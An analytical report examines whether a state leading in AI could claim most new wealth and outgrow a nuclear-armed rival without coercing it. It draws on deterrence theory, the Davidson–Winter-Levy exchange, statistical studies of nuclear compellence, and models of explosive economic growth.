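# Nuclear Deterrence and the Growth Frontier: Can an AI Leader Outgrow a Nuclear-Armed Rival Without Coercing It?

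## The argument and the terms it uses

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a dependable arsenal can be fairly confident that no rival will invade it. It has much less reason to be confident about its place in the world economy, because rivals can outgrow it without taking anything it owns.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state produces 25 of the world's 100 units of output, and over some decades it doubles its production to 50 units. Nobody attacks it, and its arsenal may well be the reason. Its government stays in office, and its people live better than they used to. Over the same decades, the rest of the world's output grows from 75 units to 4,950, and most of that growth occurs in one country far ahead in artificial intelligence. The nuclear-armed state's share of world output therefore falls from 25% to 1%.

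The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output today, and China about a fifth, according to Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Either country could be the state in the example, and either could be the one that pulls away. In this report, the leader is the country or bloc that pulls away, and the laggard is a nuclear-armed state behind it. The laggard's existing holdings are the territory, population, government and assets it controls now. The growth frontier is the wealth that no state holds yet: industries that do not exist, unowned resources on Earth, and resources in space. The question is whether a leader could take most of that frontier without threatening the laggard, and whether the laggard's nuclear weapons would help it resist.

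### Deterrence, second strikes and decisive advantage

In an interview recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained that a state deters an adversary by convincing it that acting would be a mistake, either because success seems too uncertain or seems to require too great a sacrifice, or because the punishment would outweigh the gain. Compellence is the related attempt to make someone act, stop, or give something up.

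Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two rivals both have this capability, a surprise attack by either would be suicidal. The number of warheads matters less than how many would survive, so states hide, harden and move them. Britain keeps its whole nuclear force on submarines. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers.

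Winter-Levy draws a further conclusion from the work of Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two of the main theorists of nuclear strategy. In a dispute between nuclear powers, the side that cares more and will run a higher risk of escalation is more likely to win than the side with the bigger economy or army. This limits how far a stronger state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival. It can apply pressure over many issues, but if it threatens the rival's territory or the survival of its regime, it risks a nuclear attack on its own cities.

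The last term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced it in 2014 for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how other governments might react to an American lead in AI, defines it as the ability to get one's preferred outcome across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Both definitions are about power over other people, so read strictly, neither fits a leader that produces 99% of world output but faces a laggard still able to burn down its capital. Winter-Levy complained to 80,000 Hours that the concept is underspecified and combines several different things. The example of the shrinking state supports the complaint, because the leader ends up with nearly everything and still cannot give orders to the laggard's government.

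### The argument in six steps

1. Nuclear threats protect a state's existing holdings.
2. They do not credibly protect what nobody holds.
3. AI could let one state grow much faster than the rest.
4. That state could claim most of the growth frontier.
5. The laggard would not stop it, or could not.
6. So the laggard's share of the world total becomes negligible, and the leader never has to coerce it.

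The argument's first premise concedes that the laggard will keep a working nuclear arsenal for as long as it wants one. This concession is unusual, because people who think AI will let someone dominate the world have mostly argued that it will break the laggard's deterrent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to locate and disable an adversary's nuclear forces before they could fire. If he is right, the first premise is false, but the laggard would be worse off, because it would lose its protection as well as its share.

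The second premise can be doubted because a laggard might see the leader's expansion as a threat to its survival, even if the leader touches nothing the laggard owns. It might then threaten the leader as if its survival were at stake.

The premise about growth attracts the most objections, and Davidson raises several of them himself. Most economists do not expect growth to speed up much with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. If growth does speed up, other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. They could also copy what the leader invents, a process economists call technological diffusion. Davidson considers diffusion the most serious problem for his case.

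States might divide new resources roughly in line with their existing weight, which would count against the premise that one state could claim most of the frontier. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, leaving every country's share unchanged. Legal limits on claiming unowned places also bear on that premise.

The fifth premise fails if the laggard attacks or sabotages the leader in time. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines whether China would strike American AI projects to prevent the United States from reaching superintelligence alone. He points out that a leader can expand in small steps, so that no single step gives the laggard an obvious moment to act. But he adds that a vague threat can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is more careful than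 it would be if NATO countries never fired.

One objection leaves all five premises standing and asks why a rich, safe country should mind having a small share.

The conclusion's claim that the leader "never has to coerce it" is also true only if the leader simply keeps its inventions to itself, without using access to them to force concessions. Davidson's route requires the leader to keep its technology away from others by blocking sales its own companies would like to make, and perhaps by extending today's export controls on AI chips. Refusing to sell something is not ordinarily coercion, but threatening to cut off a supply that another country depends on unless it gives way is. Davidson presents the route as involving no aggression towards other countries, yet describes "forcibly excluding" other democracies from trade when discussing whether Americans would support such a policy.

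### Where the argument comes from

The steps come from several writers, and none of the texts discussed here contains all six. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, March 2025) contains an early version of the first two. It disputes the common claim that whoever wins the race to AGI will "rule the world", arguing that the winner will not if AGI leaves deterrence intact. On this view, a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory, but it could no longer police the globe, because it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over, say, Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. This is very close to saying that nuclear threats protect what a state already has and not much else. But the paper is about military reach into regions where other people already live and have claims, and it does not discuss economic growth.

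Davidson's essay, published on 20 August 2025, added the argument about growth. It begins from Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson writes that military dominance is the obvious way to reach one, and asks whether the country that leads in AI could instead do so peacefully, by outgrowing everyone else without breaking international norms.

Davidson offers two arguments. The main one is that after AGI an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces still more output, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. Under this superexponential growth, a larger economy also grows faster, and an early lead widens until the leader produces over 99% of total output. After working through the objections, Davidson attaches demanding conditions to this claim. The leader, or its trading bloc, must start with more than half of world output, accept lower output for a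 while as it loosens its ties with the rest of the world, and be well enough organised at home to stop its technology from leaking. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states, but he accepts that a bloc led by China could likewise outgrow the US-led one.

The other argument is about claiming things that nobody owns: the high seas, patents, and above all the sunlight that misses the Earth, which is nearly all of it. Davidson thinks this would matter even if every country took space resources only in proportion to its economy. A country with 90% of world output might keep that share only until technology stopped improving and the others caught up. If it claimed 90% of the solar system in the meantime, the others would have too few resources left to catch up.

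He calls the conclusions "lightly held" and says twice that he is setting aside whether other countries would use force to stop this. The essay does not discuss nuclear weapons.

Winter-Levy wrote to him about that, and Davidson posted the exchange under the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay. Winter-Levy objects to the step from wealth to domination. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy, because more wealth could support a larger and better army. A second-strike capability removes that dependence. The American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States dominates neither country. More growth would not change this, Winter-Levy argued, so long as each can threaten enormous damage "on any issue of sufficient importance to either regime". Deterrence is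 therefore a binding obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage, whatever AI does for the economy.

Davidson agreed that leaving this out was "an oversight" and gave two answers. The first was that outgrowing the world is enough to control civilisation's long-run future, because people will eventually settle space and Russia and North Korea will then hold "the tiniest fraction of total resources", whatever they can still threaten on Earth. He admitted that this is a bit different from his original definition. The second answer, which he called more speculative, was that an economic lead of this size would bring a technological lead, which at some point would probably let the leader remove the laggard's second strike.

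Settling the future by holding nearly all of it keeps the route peaceful, but it means giving up the claim that the leader dominates anyone. Removing the laggard's second strike would support that claim, but it is hard to call that peaceful, because a state that can disarm its rival at will has coercive power over it, even if it never says so. Of the two answers, only the one about the long-run future supports the six steps.

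Winter-Levy and Lalwani set out their position more fully for 80,000 Hours. They see deterrence as a key check on what even a technologically very powerful state can impose on a weaker one. While deterrence lasts, AI may give a state large economic and military advantages without complete domination, but if AI destroys it, one state could become unrivalled in its power to threaten others. They think the balance favours the defender, because an attacker would have to find and destroy almost everything at once in an untested attack, though they allow that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods. They also doubt that technical superiority easily leads to political control, and cite the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

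Near the end, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a state with superintelligent AI could bypass nuclear weapons and coerce its nuclear-armed peers through economic, informational or cyber channels. Winter-Levy said it was certainly possible that new kinds of competition would "route around nuclear weapons". He still expected deterrence to constrain states because, he said, the record of using sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear-armed opponents is "extremely mixed". They did not discuss what happens if the leader wants nothing from the laggard.

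A forum essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, comes closest to putting the parts of this argument together. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China fill their interiors with self-replicating factories while Russia, with almost no AI industry, loses economic influence until only its nuclear weapons are left. The essay suggests that it may be enough to "outgrow and outlast" such a rival. But it envisions a political collapse like the Soviet Union's, and it considers deniable attacks on a rival's industry as one way to bring that about. The six-step argument claims less, because it allows the laggard to stay stable, and even prosper, indefinitely.

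Writers also differ on how much of this has to happen in space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, another forum post, treats economic strength on Earth mainly as a way to win the next contest, for the solar system. Davidson commented on the post that Earth may have enough room for growth for a country to gain a decisive advantage without leaving it, though he said he might be wrong.

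### Coercion and shares

Davidson and Winter-Levy disagree largely because they are answering different questions. Winter-Levy asks whether the leader could make a nuclear-armed state do something it strongly opposes. Davidson, in the reply about the long-run future, asks what share of everything the leader would end up holding. Both can be right, because a leader could own nearly all the world's productive wealth and still have no say in who governs the laggard.

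Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party is out of power or if China is no longer a great power. He lists the strength of nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that China would expect this to happen. Deterrence is a good reason to doubt that a foreign state could overthrow the Party, but it has much less bearing on whether China remains a great power, because China could lose that status just because a rival's economy grew much faster.

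The two men's positions conflict over the long run. If Davidson is right that a big enough lead eventually gives the leader the means to disarm the laggard, then a gap in shares today becomes coercive power later, and the laggard is safe only until then. Winter-Levy and Lalwani would answer that a defender can keep its missiles hidden without being at the technological frontier, and that some of the best countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads, are cheap.

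They also conflict over what a nuclear threat can cover. Winter-Levy's limit on coercion depends on how much an issue matters to the regime, not on who owns what. The six steps depend on ownership, because they require a nuclear threat to cover existing holdings but not the frontier. A government that expected its share to fall from 25% to 1% might well decide that this mattered enough to justify a threat. It would then have to persuade the leader that it would risk its own cities over a mine on the Moon or an industry in another country.

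## What a nuclear threat can and cannot protect

Whether a leader would believe such a threat depends a good deal on what the laggard demands and who already holds the thing in dispute.

### Deterring and compelling

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained why it is easier to deter than to compel. A deterring state announces what it will punish and then waits. If its opponent does nothing, the threat has worked, and the opponent never has to admit that it held back out of fear. A state that wants to compel needs a deadline, because an opponent can put off an undated demand indefinitely. It usually also has to start something painful or dangerous and keep it up until the opponent gives way. The opponent then has to back down in public, without knowing whether another demand will follow.

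In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that when two states can each destroy the other, the one defending the status quo usually has the advantage. It is likely to have the greater resolve, because governments tend to care more about keeping what they have than about gaining something new. The state that wants a change also has to make the first dangerous move.

Nuclear coercion also has a practical problem, which *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017), a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, puts at the centre of its theory. A coercer often wants to seize something, such as a city or a group of hostages, and a nuclear weapon can only destroy it. The coercer could threaten to burn its opponent's capital instead, but carrying out that threat would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and the prize is rarely worth so much. A state defending itself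 more often believes that its existence is at stake, so its threats are easier to believe.

A nuclear threat is therefore most credible when the state making it could lose everything, when both sides can see the line, and when the other side can comply by not crossing it. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Acton and Panda, 2026), likewise gives existential danger as the most obvious case of a credible nuclear threat.

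By that standard, the argument's first premise slightly overstates the laggard's protection, because nuclear weapons do not protect all holdings equally well. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Britain had to send a fleet to get them back. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region during the present war. Neither Britain nor Russia used its nuclear weapons in response, presumably because its survival was not in question. An arsenal protects a capital far better than a remote island or a strip of borderland. This hardly matters to the six-step argument, because the leader in it does not seek even the laggard's outlying territory.

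### A factory, a stretch of seabed and a lunar base

Suppose the leader opens a factory on its own soil, in an industry that did not exist five years earlier. The laggard owns no part of it. One factory makes no visible difference to the laggard's security, so a threat of nuclear war over it would sound absurd. The laggard would also struggle to say what line the leader had crossed, because it may not learn what the factory makes until the factory is running. By then the laggard can only demand that the leader close the factory or share the technology. Either demand is compellence, and the status quo now favours the leader because it is defending something it already has.

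A nuclear threat is better suited to keeping the leader out of a stretch of deep seabed. Both governments can find the place on a chart, and mining ships are easy to see. The laggard can tell the leader to keep out before the first ship arrives, which is deterrence. But the threat would be weak because the leader would know that the laggard was risking its cities over metal it does not own and may not be able to mine.

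A lunar base is similar. The laggard could forbid anyone to build on a particular ridge near the Moon's south pole, and it could easily tell whether the leader had obeyed. But the leader could build on the next ridge instead. If it built on the forbidden ridge anyway, the laggard would then have to make it leave.

So the second premise is strongest for new industries and weaker for places such as the Moon. A threat to keep everyone off the Moon is at least deterrent in form. If it worked, it would stop the leader from gaining there, but the laggard would get nothing from the Moon either. A demand for a share of the proceeds is compellent no matter when the laggard makes it, because the leader has to hand something over.

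Timing makes this worse for the laggard. The laggard can make a deterrent threat only before the leader arrives, when the resource is still worth little and few would believe that anyone would fight for it. Twenty years later the resource may be worth a great deal and the threat might be more credible, but the leader will already be there.

### Gains that nobody had time to forbid

Delaney's point that a leader can expand in small steps has a close counterpart in research on territory. A fait accompli is a gain that a state takes before others can respond, leaving them to accept it or escalate. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) describes a challenger looking for ways to gain something unilaterally while its adversary tries to draw red lines in time to prevent it. He thinks most accounts of international crises pay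 too little attention to faits accomplis and instead describe states making gains through threats that their opponents believe.

Using data on every such land grab since 1918, Altman found that states gain territory this way far more often than by coercing another state into ceding it. Two-thirds of the grabs took place in what Altman calls gray areas, such as islands between two countries or ambiguous stretches of border, where a state has a better chance of taking territory without starting a war. The growth frontier is even grayer because, unlike an ambiguous border, it doesn't have a claimant on each side.

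The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's new book *Taking Territory*, describes a set of 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small territory and tried to avoid a war.

In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman argued that a state can credibly deter an outright attack and still fail to deter a fait accompli. He added that declaring a clear policy is "no panacea". Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, point out that an adversary can ignore a red line. The state that drew it then has to carry out its threat or show that it was bluffing.

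The places in Altman's data are mostly minor, which limits the comparison. An article in War on the Rocks sums up most of the cases as small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration, so they are a poor guide to a grab for somewhere like Taiwan. *Threading the Needle* (2025) recounts that Elbridge Colby, now the American under secretary of defense for policy, worried in 2021 that China might seize the island and leave America's allies with a situation they would consider "too difficult, costly, and risky to reverse". This limit matters less for the seabed or the Moon, which are emptier than anything in the data. A second reason for caution is that no state has ever used a series of small grabs to take most of the world's wealth, and a laggard that tolerated the first hundred mines might object to later ones.

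The other reason is that a challenger can misjudge a fait accompli and start a war. Many of the wars since 1945 began this way, according to the Dickey Center's account of the book, and Altman told NSI that a miscalculated fait accompli by Russia or China was probably the most likely path to war with either country. A leader that relied on the laggard's patience at every step could start a war by misjudging it once.

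### How often nuclear threats have worked

A 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* contained two statistical studies of nuclear coercion that seemed to contradict each other. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, concluded that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". Matthew Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win.

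Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, which they analyse at greater length in *Standoffs*, cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. States sometimes made threats jointly, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. A threat counts as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger using force.

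Nuclear-armed challengers got what they demanded 20% of the time, and other challengers 32%. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target had none, which ought to be the easiest case, the rate was 16%, against 33% in all other cases. The failures include American demands that North Korea release the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and that Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979, though neither target would have given up much by complying.

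These raw rates do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other differences, the predicted success rate was 29% for a nuclear challenger and 41% for a non-nuclear one, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found no advantage for nuclear states when they counted warheads, compared the two sides' arsenals or relaxed the definition of success.

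Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) reports that his data contain 52 pairs of states in 20 crises. Kroenig reasons that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he called the result "strong and unambiguous" and noted that the other study used different explanatory variables and a different outcome.

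Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Kroenig measures who won a crisis, and a state can win a crisis without compelling anyone. During the Congo hostage crisis of 1964, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued civilians from rebels, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database Kroenig used records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat. *Standoffs* objects that the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. Many studies also treat the 1991 Gulf War as an American crisis victory, but the war happened because Iraq had rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait. About 85% of the crisis observations in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat.

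The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023) describes how Abby Fanlo and a co-author used the same database to test how large a nuclear advantage has to be before it helps, trying every possible threshold. The superior side does better, as Kroenig found, if one extra warhead counts as superiority, but the advantage disappears if superiority requires at least twice as many warheads. Where one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred its adversary 82% of the time. There have not been many nuclear crises, so the exact percentages at the extremes deserve little weight, but the weaker side clearly has not been helpless.

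According to *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, the academic article behind the Carnegie piece, a state with a vastly inferior arsenal will give in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would threaten its existence too. The crises on record are therefore the ones in which the weaker state felt it could not back down, and they show what a small nuclear power can do when cornered. A rival's new industry does not put a state in that position, so on the same reasoning a state with a small arsenal would let it pass and there would be no crisis to record. A laggard with an arsenal like Russia's would have less reason to let it pass.

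More generally, success rates don't account for how much a state demands. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives the example of a strong state that demands 90% of whatever is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30%, each getting its way half the time. Their success rates are identical, though the strong state has more leverage. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states had chosen the hardest disputes and found that 51% of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. That answers part of the objection, but territorial demands also vary in size, from a single outpost to a province. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley, reviewing Sechser and Fuhrmann's book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, questioned whether some results depended on which state they had labelled the challenger, and gave the Cuban missile crisis as an example.

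Downes and Glaser think both camps have mostly counted disputes in which a state had nuclear weapons, when they should have counted those in which it threatened to use them. Only 6 of the 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involved a nuclear threat. In a draft of the article since published as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser found ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945. Three plausibly worked: the American threat to drop more atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the American demand that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, which was meant to bring China back to border talks.

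Such threats still work three times in ten, and Downes and Glaser expect them to succeed occasionally, when the state making them cares a great deal and can prove it or when the target did not see the threat coming. Whether having more warheads helps is also still disputed. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the theory behind nuclear superiority incoherent and the policies it supports dangerous. Even if Kroenig is right that the side with more warheads has an advantage, this would not help a laggard for long, because a leader with many times the laggard's output could build more warheads whenever it liked.

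### Nuclear states that fell behind

Some nuclear powers' share of world output has fallen despite their arsenals. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the Soviet Union produced 9.4% of world output in 1973 and 7.3% in 1990. Its stockpile grew from about 16,000 warheads in 1973 to a peak of about 40,000 in 1986, according to estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The country still had well over 20,000 warheads when it broke up into fifteen states at the end of 1991. The warheads had deterred invasion, but they could not make the economy grow or stop the republics from leaving.

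Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal and now produces about 2% of world output at market exchange rates. Winter-Levy puts the ratio between the American and Russian economies at 15 to one. That is slightly high on World Bank figures for 2024, which are roughly $29 trillion and $2.2 trillion, a ratio of about 13. Adjusting for lower Russian prices reduces the ratio to about four, which is probably the better guide to how many shells and soldiers Russia can pay for. Acton and Panda estimate that Russia has a few hundred more nuclear warheads than the United States.

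Russia's arsenal has given it some influence beyond its borders. Acton and Panda think it probably made the United States more reluctant to admit Ukraine to NATO, and they note that arms control is perhaps the only subject on which the United States treats Russia as an equal. But the arsenal did not keep Ukraine in Russia's sphere of influence.

North Korea is the more extreme case. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American and South Korean economies together were 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. North Korea publishes no proper accounts, but South Korea's central bank put the North's national income for 2024 at a little over $30 billion. The other two economies came to about $31 trillion, so his ratio is about right. North Korea used its nuclear programme as leverage in more than twenty years of intermittent talks, and according to Acton and Panda it sometimes won concrete concessions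 such as energy aid. The concessions were limited, and Washington never accepted a broader political settlement, but the North Korean government survived.

North Korea shows that a regime can be secure with a tiny share of world output, since its share is already about as negligible as a laggard's would become under the six-step argument. It is weaker evidence about whether an arsenal can prevent decline, because North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006, long after it had fallen far behind the South. The Soviet Union is the better test because it was a nuclear superpower before its decline began.

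None of these countries faced a rival with explosive growth. The US economy normally grows 2% or 3% a year and takes a generation to double, so Soviet leaders never had to decide in any single year whether to act before it was too late. A lagging country whose rival doubled its output every year or two would know that it had very little time. It might accept risks that Soviet leaders did not, but the historical record doesn't show whether it would.

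### Declaring a new vital interest

A laggard could announce that a fair share of the frontier is now one of its vital interests. States have made nuclear threats to protect things they do not own, and others have taken those threats seriously. The United States, for example, extends its nuclear protection to more than thirty allies, including the other members of NATO.

The American promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons was always hard to believe. In the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, Gavin, a historian, recalls the old question of whether an American president would trade Pittsburgh for Paris. To persuade people that the answer might be yes, the United States reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first, built weapons aimed at its adversary's forces, and adopted strategies that looked pre-emptive.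 It also put low-yield nuclear weapons on allied soil, as Acton and Panda describe, flew bombers in plain view, and gave allies a say in nuclear policy. After decades of these efforts, some allies still doubt the promise.

West Berlin was the hardest place to protect. It lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and the Soviet Union could cut it off at will. In the summer of 1961, according to Gavin's account in the Texas National Security Review, American planners considered sending a division up the motorway to relieve the city. They concluded that if the division were lost, they would have to use nuclear weapons fairly quickly. In a memo that President Kennedy read, Schelling suggested that the United States might fire a nuclear weapon to signal its resolve. Another adviser, Paul Nitze, replied that the Soviets would probably mistake this for a full attack.

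The West never had to carry out its war plans for West Berlin. The Soviet Union tried to push the Western powers out of the city in 1958 and again in 1961, and reinforced its demands with about twenty nuclear tests the first time and about fifty the second. Downes and Glaser count both attempts as failures. Although the war plans were odd, the Western position was credible because Western soldiers were already in the city. The Soviets could not have taken it without killing some of them, and could avoid a war by leaving the city alone. Soldiers stationed where an attacker would have to fight them are known as a tripwire. Altman told NSI that tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli, and cited West Berlin as the precedent.

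A laggard could also use tripwires, but only in places it had reached. A crew on the Moon or a mining station on the seabed would work as a tripwire for the ground it occupied, which would then be one of the laggard's holdings. It would not protect a ridge ten kilometres away. The laggard has no equivalent for a new industry, since it cannot station troops in the leader's factories.

Even when a state already occupies territory, a nuclear threat does not always protect it. Since 2022 Russia has annexed four regions of Ukraine where it had troops, and President Putin has threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend them. Acton and Panda point out that Ukraine has kept trying to take them back. Annexation did not persuade Ukraine that Russia would defend the regions as it would defend Moscow. The comparison is imperfect, because Ukraine is fighting for its own land, and an AI leader is unlikely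 to care as much about its next mine.

That difference gives the laggard its best argument. If the leader has little at stake in any one mine, it might give the mine up to avoid even a slight risk of nuclear war. It might also pay the laggard to stop complaining, much as other countries sent North Korea energy aid. A leader that produced nearly everything would barely notice the cost. But a leader that gave up one mine under threat would expect the same threat over the next, so it has a reason to refuse the first time. And a payment too small for the leader to notice would still leave the laggard with a negligible share.

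The closest thing the laggard has to a precedent is the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union put missiles on the territory of a willing ally and took nothing from the United States. Kennedy declared the missiles intolerable anyway, raised the nuclear alert level, and got them removed. Compellence thus worked over something the United States did not own, although Downes and Glaser add that both states achieved some success. But the missiles could destroy American cities, and the American arsenal was about eight times the size of the Soviet one. The demand was also unusually easy to satisfy, because surveillance aircraft could photograph the missiles and removing them settled the dispute. A laggard that forced its rival to close a factory would face the same problem with other factories the following year.

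The laggard could avoid that by making a single threat about the leader's overall output, for instance that it would not tolerate a rival with more than 60% of the world's total. The stakes would then be large enough to make the threat less absurd, but nobody could say when the leader had crossed the line. The American economy is 13 times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates but four times after adjusting for price differences. The laggard would first have to convince others that its measure was the right one before acting on its threat.

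Schelling's remedy for a threat that isn't credible was to leave something to chance. The laggard could put its forces on alert and move missiles about, so that its rival might give in for fear of an accident, without the laggard having to promise to destroy itself over world output. National leaders have seldom liked this idea, because it means giving up control of events that could kill them. Gavin says that Richard Nixon is the only American president he can find who was really willing to try it, and that even Nixon backed off in the end. Nixon's alert of October 1969 was supposed to make Moscow put pressure on North Vietnam, but according to Downes and Glaser, he never clearly connected it to a demand, and the Soviets were left guessing what he wanted. A laggard that went on alert over a rival's growth rate would find it even harder to make its demand clear.

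## How a faster-growing economy takes over the total

A rival's growth rate would justify a nuclear alert only if it could shift shares of total output as much as the argument describes. The third premise holds that AI could let one state grow much faster than the rest. How quickly shares would then shift follows arithmetically from the growth rates, which economists dispute.

Suppose the leader's output grows at a constant rate g1 and the rest of the world's at g2, with continuous compounding. After t years, the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's equals the starting ratio multiplied by

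e^((g1 − g2)t)

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the two rates counts. If both economies grow at 2%, or both at 40%, shares stay where they are.

A leader with 25% of world output produces one third as much as the rest of the world combined. To reach 99%, it must produce 99 times as much as the rest, so the ratio has to rise 297-fold. If the leader grows at 30% a year and the rest at 3%, that takes about 21 years. If the leader doubles its output every year, it takes about 9. The table shows other cases, with the rest of the world growing at 3% throughout.

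| Leader's growth rate | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 220 | 659 | 1,139 |
| 5% | 55 | 165 | 285 |
| 13% | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| 30% | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 5 | 9 |

If its economy grew half a percentage point faster than the rest of the world's, the leader would need longer to reach 99% of world output than most states have existed. With a lead of 27 points, it reaches half of world output in four years and 99% in 21. Over those 21 years, the rest of the world's output rises by 88%, close to the doubling in the example of the shrinking state.

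The 30% rate is the threshold Davidson (2021) used for "explosive" growth in world output in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Aschenbrenner forecast growth of 30% a year or more by the end of this decade, and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets his forecast beside several milder ones. Statistical offices would report a continuously compounded 30% as 35%. If 30% is the reported rate, reaching 99% takes between 24 and 25 years.

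### Growth that rises with size

The table assumes the leader can stay ahead for decades. Davidson expects this because of a feedback loop between output and labour. Today a country that produces more can buy more machines but not more people, and extra machines for the same number of workers bring smaller and smaller gains. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend its extra output on machines that do the work of people. Twice the output would pay for twice the equipment and twice the labour, which together could double output again. Some of the new labour would do research, so each round would also be more productive than the one before.

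Davidson's 2021 report found that world growth sped up over the last 10,000 years because higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in output per person in the most advanced economies has been roughly constant for 150 years. AI labour would restore the loop, because higher output could pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas.

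In the later essay for Forethought, Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the economy's starting output and k is a constant. The economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two economies start out producing 60 and 40 units, the smaller one has reached 100 by the time the leader has grown tenfold, to 600, and the leader's share has risen from 60% to about 86%. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, to 6,000, the smaller one has reached about 118, and the leader's share is about 98%. The smaller economy never gets past 120 in this model, because the leader's output becomes infinite when the smaller economy reaches that level. If the leader's growth rate starts at 3%, growing tenfold takes 30 years and growing a hundredfold takes only three years more.

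No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation can hold only for a while. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that when AI systems improve AI, each round of improvement takes some minimum time, so progress eventually stops accelerating and becomes exponential, at a steady but very fast rate. If whole economies behaved like that, their shares would stop changing once both were growing at the same maximum rate.

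The leader's final share of output would depend on how fast growth eventually became. A footnote to the Forethought essay describes a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the laggard's, which at 3% growth puts it about 14 years ahead. Both economies follow the same accelerating path, with the laggard always 14 years behind. If output ends up doubling every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much, which is over 99% of their combined output. But if growth levels off at 10% a year, the leader produces only about four times as much, or about 80% of the total, and the laggard still has a substantial share.

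The equation also assumes that an economy's growth depends only on its own size, and its result depends mostly on this assumption. If both economies bought the same AI in the same year and sped up on the same schedule, they could go from 3% growth to 50% and still hold 60% and 40% of the total. Size also hasn't made countries grow faster in recent decades. For most of that time, China grew much faster than the United States from a much smaller base, partly by copying technology that others had developed.

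### Trading blocs

Davidson takes seriously the objection that countries that trade share the benefits of one another's growth, so the relevant unit may be a trading bloc. Suppose the United States, with 25% of world output, cut itself off while the other 75% traded freely. Under the equation, the larger bloc would grow three times as fast from the first day, and by the time its output became infinite, American output would have grown by only 50%.

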